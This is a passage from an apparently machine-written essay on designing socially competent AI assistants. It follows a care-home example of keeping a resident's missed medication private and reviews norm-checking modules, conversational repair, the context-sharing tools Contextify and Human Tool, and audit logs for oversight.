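| To deal with | Predictable but stiff | Fluent | Fluent until the module steps in |
| When something new happens | No rule applies, or the wrong one does | The model improvises | The model improvises within the written norms |
| What people can inspect | The rules and when they applied | The instructions and the model's own explanations | The rules, but not how the model read the scene |
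| Typical failure | Obeys a rule in a case it wasn't meant for | Copies a bad custom or misreads the situation | Checks the wrong norms because of a wrong description |

The last failure occurs when the model gives the module a wrong description of the lounge, because the module has no other information about it. If the model reports a "private talk with a resident" when the daughter is standing behind the armchair, the module will correctly apply the norms for private talks and let the assistant discuss the pill. In NormAct, descriptions written by people greatly improved compliance, which suggests that describing the situation deserves at least as much attention as the norms.

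The module can also make the model less fluent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant makes 40 harmless remarks in an evening and the module wrongly stops 2% of them. It will then cut the assistant off at least once on 55% of evenings (1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55). If it wrongly stopped only 0.5%, this would fall to 18%. But if the home achieves this by making the module less strict, more harmful remarks will get through. A more promising remedy is to have the module check only remarks that pass on information about a resident.

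The mixed design still looks the best of the three for the care home, because it can apply fixed rules to disclosures and leave the rest of the conversation free. But an agent built this way will sometimes misread people, and what happens then depends partly on how it recovers.

### Disruption and repair

*Towards socially-competent and culturally-adaptive artificial agents* (Bassetti, Blanzieri and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the functional side of every encounter, which is the task, from the expressive side, which concerns people's roles, reputations and relationships. In its example, a customer orders coffee from an artificial bartender. Taking the order is purely functional, and a few logical formulas can represent it. Then the customer drops the box of sugar on the counter, apologises and complains of being clumsy today. The order is unaffected, but a bartender who replies only with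 the price has ignored an apology. Replying "Don't worry, there are days like that" would put things right.

An encounter can also go wrong when someone raises a topic that doesn't belong in it. Bassetti and colleagues borrow an image from the sociologist Erving Goffman, in which a membrane surrounds each social occasion and keeps such topics out. At a friend's party in a Western country, for example, guests don't bring up each other's salaries. If somebody does, the conversation may suddenly stop being friendly. The excluded topics depend on both the culture and the occasion.

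Bassetti and colleagues argue that the expressive side is present throughout, including during practical work. They object to other researchers' separation of rituals, such as greetings, from practical activities. If they are right, a designer can't deal with the expressive side just by adding a polite opening and goodbye. If the resident tells the assistant about her pill and adds, "I'm being silly," a reply that gives only the facts about missed doses answers the functional part of what she said but leaves her embarrassed.

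In 2023 Bassetti and colleagues thought artificial agents couldn't yet handle such moments. Language models now produce consoling remarks easily, but noticing when one is needed and stopping after one are still difficult.

The session with the factory worker and the bearing stalled because of a disruption on the functional side. The developers were now training a different model, and nobody had told him. The session resumed once they explained this.

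The same project had trouble with things that blocked the camera's view. When the developers asked workers to move them, the workers often moved them the wrong way. The developers then marked the camera's field of view on the workbench with tape, and collected good data far more often. Both repairs showed one missing piece of context to the person who needed it, without requiring a full model of the factory.

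The system itself repaired nothing in these cases. Developers noticed the problems because they were there to hear the worker hesitate aloud. A resident who feels misunderstood by the assistant may say nothing and stop confiding in it, and then nobody will know there is anything to repair. Watkins and colleagues also give no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

### Tools for sharing context

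Some systems from 2026 make context visible from the start, so that people can correct it before it causes trouble. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Contextify, a system for conversations with a language model. An ordinary chat keeps everything in a single sequence, and a user who tells the model to ignore something can't check whether it has. Contextify displays each message as a point on a map. Users can edit a message, switch it off without deleting it, or start a side branch that doesn't affect the main conversation. The AI can suggest starting a branch or returning to the main conversation, but nothing changes until the user agrees.

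Six people each spent 15 minutes designing a product with Contextify and 15 minutes designing another with ChatGPT. They wanted different things. Two kept a tidy main conversation, one explored several ideas in parallel, and three preferred to leave the organising to the AI. Several liked suggestions about structure, and one said, "without an agent like this, I often forget to branch." The same participant welcomed suggestions while brainstorming but found them disruptive after settling on a direction. Some also wanted to be able to put a suggestion aside and decide later, instead of having to choose "accept" or "reject".

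A study with six users can show what kinds of behaviour to expect, but not how common each kind is or whether the designs improved. Contextify also had only one user per conversation. In the care home, the resident might switch off her confession while the nurse still needed to know about the pill, so a shared map would need rules about who may change what.

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes such rules part of the design. It builds on an analysis of many studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that working together tends to improve results when people are better than the AI at a task, but often worsens them when the AI is better. Tang and colleagues suspect that results worsen because people still do the coordinating, so in their system the AI leads and calls on people when it needs them. The system stores a profile of each person's capabilities, such as creativity;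 information, such as private preferences; and authority, which covers the decisions that need the person's approval and what the AI may be told.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 32 people aged 21 to 35, half of whom planned trips while the other half outlined stories. Each person also did a similar task with an ordinary assistant based on the same model, GPT-4o. They report better performance and more engaged collaboration with their system, and a lower workload on tasks where AI has the advantage. The results are encouraging for tasks in which everybody wants the same thing, but none of the participants had to decide whose wishes should prevail, which is the difficulty with the pill.

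Dourish's objection also applies to the profiles. Participants filled in a questionnaire before the study, and the system relied on their answers. A resident might agree in March that her daughter may know about her medicines, but feel differently on the evening she herself skips a dose. The assistant would do better to treat her answer as a starting point and ask her again when it matters.

### Ease and inspection

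De Vos and colleagues describe a basic trade-off between the autonomy a system gives its agents and the control it keeps over them. Natural conversation raises a similar difficulty, because people can't check the assistant's improvised remarks in advance as they can fixed sentences. Victor Charpenay, a speaker at their seminar, argues that people should give up natural conversation and use the machines' formal language, for instance through a graphical interface, because machines will far outnumber people in such systems. That might suit the manager who maintains the rules, but a resident is unlikely to confide in an assistant through such an interface.

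However, people don't all need to see the same thing. One of Contextify's users suggested that the human interface should show vague, high-level content while the AI works with a clearer structure underneath. The assistant could talk freely in the lounge and keep a plain log of how it interpreted the situation, which norms it applied and whom it told. The manager or a resident's advocate could read the log the next day. The log wouldn't prevent a disclosure, and recording private conversations creates another privacy problem, so the home would have to decide who may read it.

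Some stiffness is worth keeping, though. The agent should give the daughter the same refusal every night, because a more graceful reply that varied with what happened that evening would reveal what her mother wants kept private.
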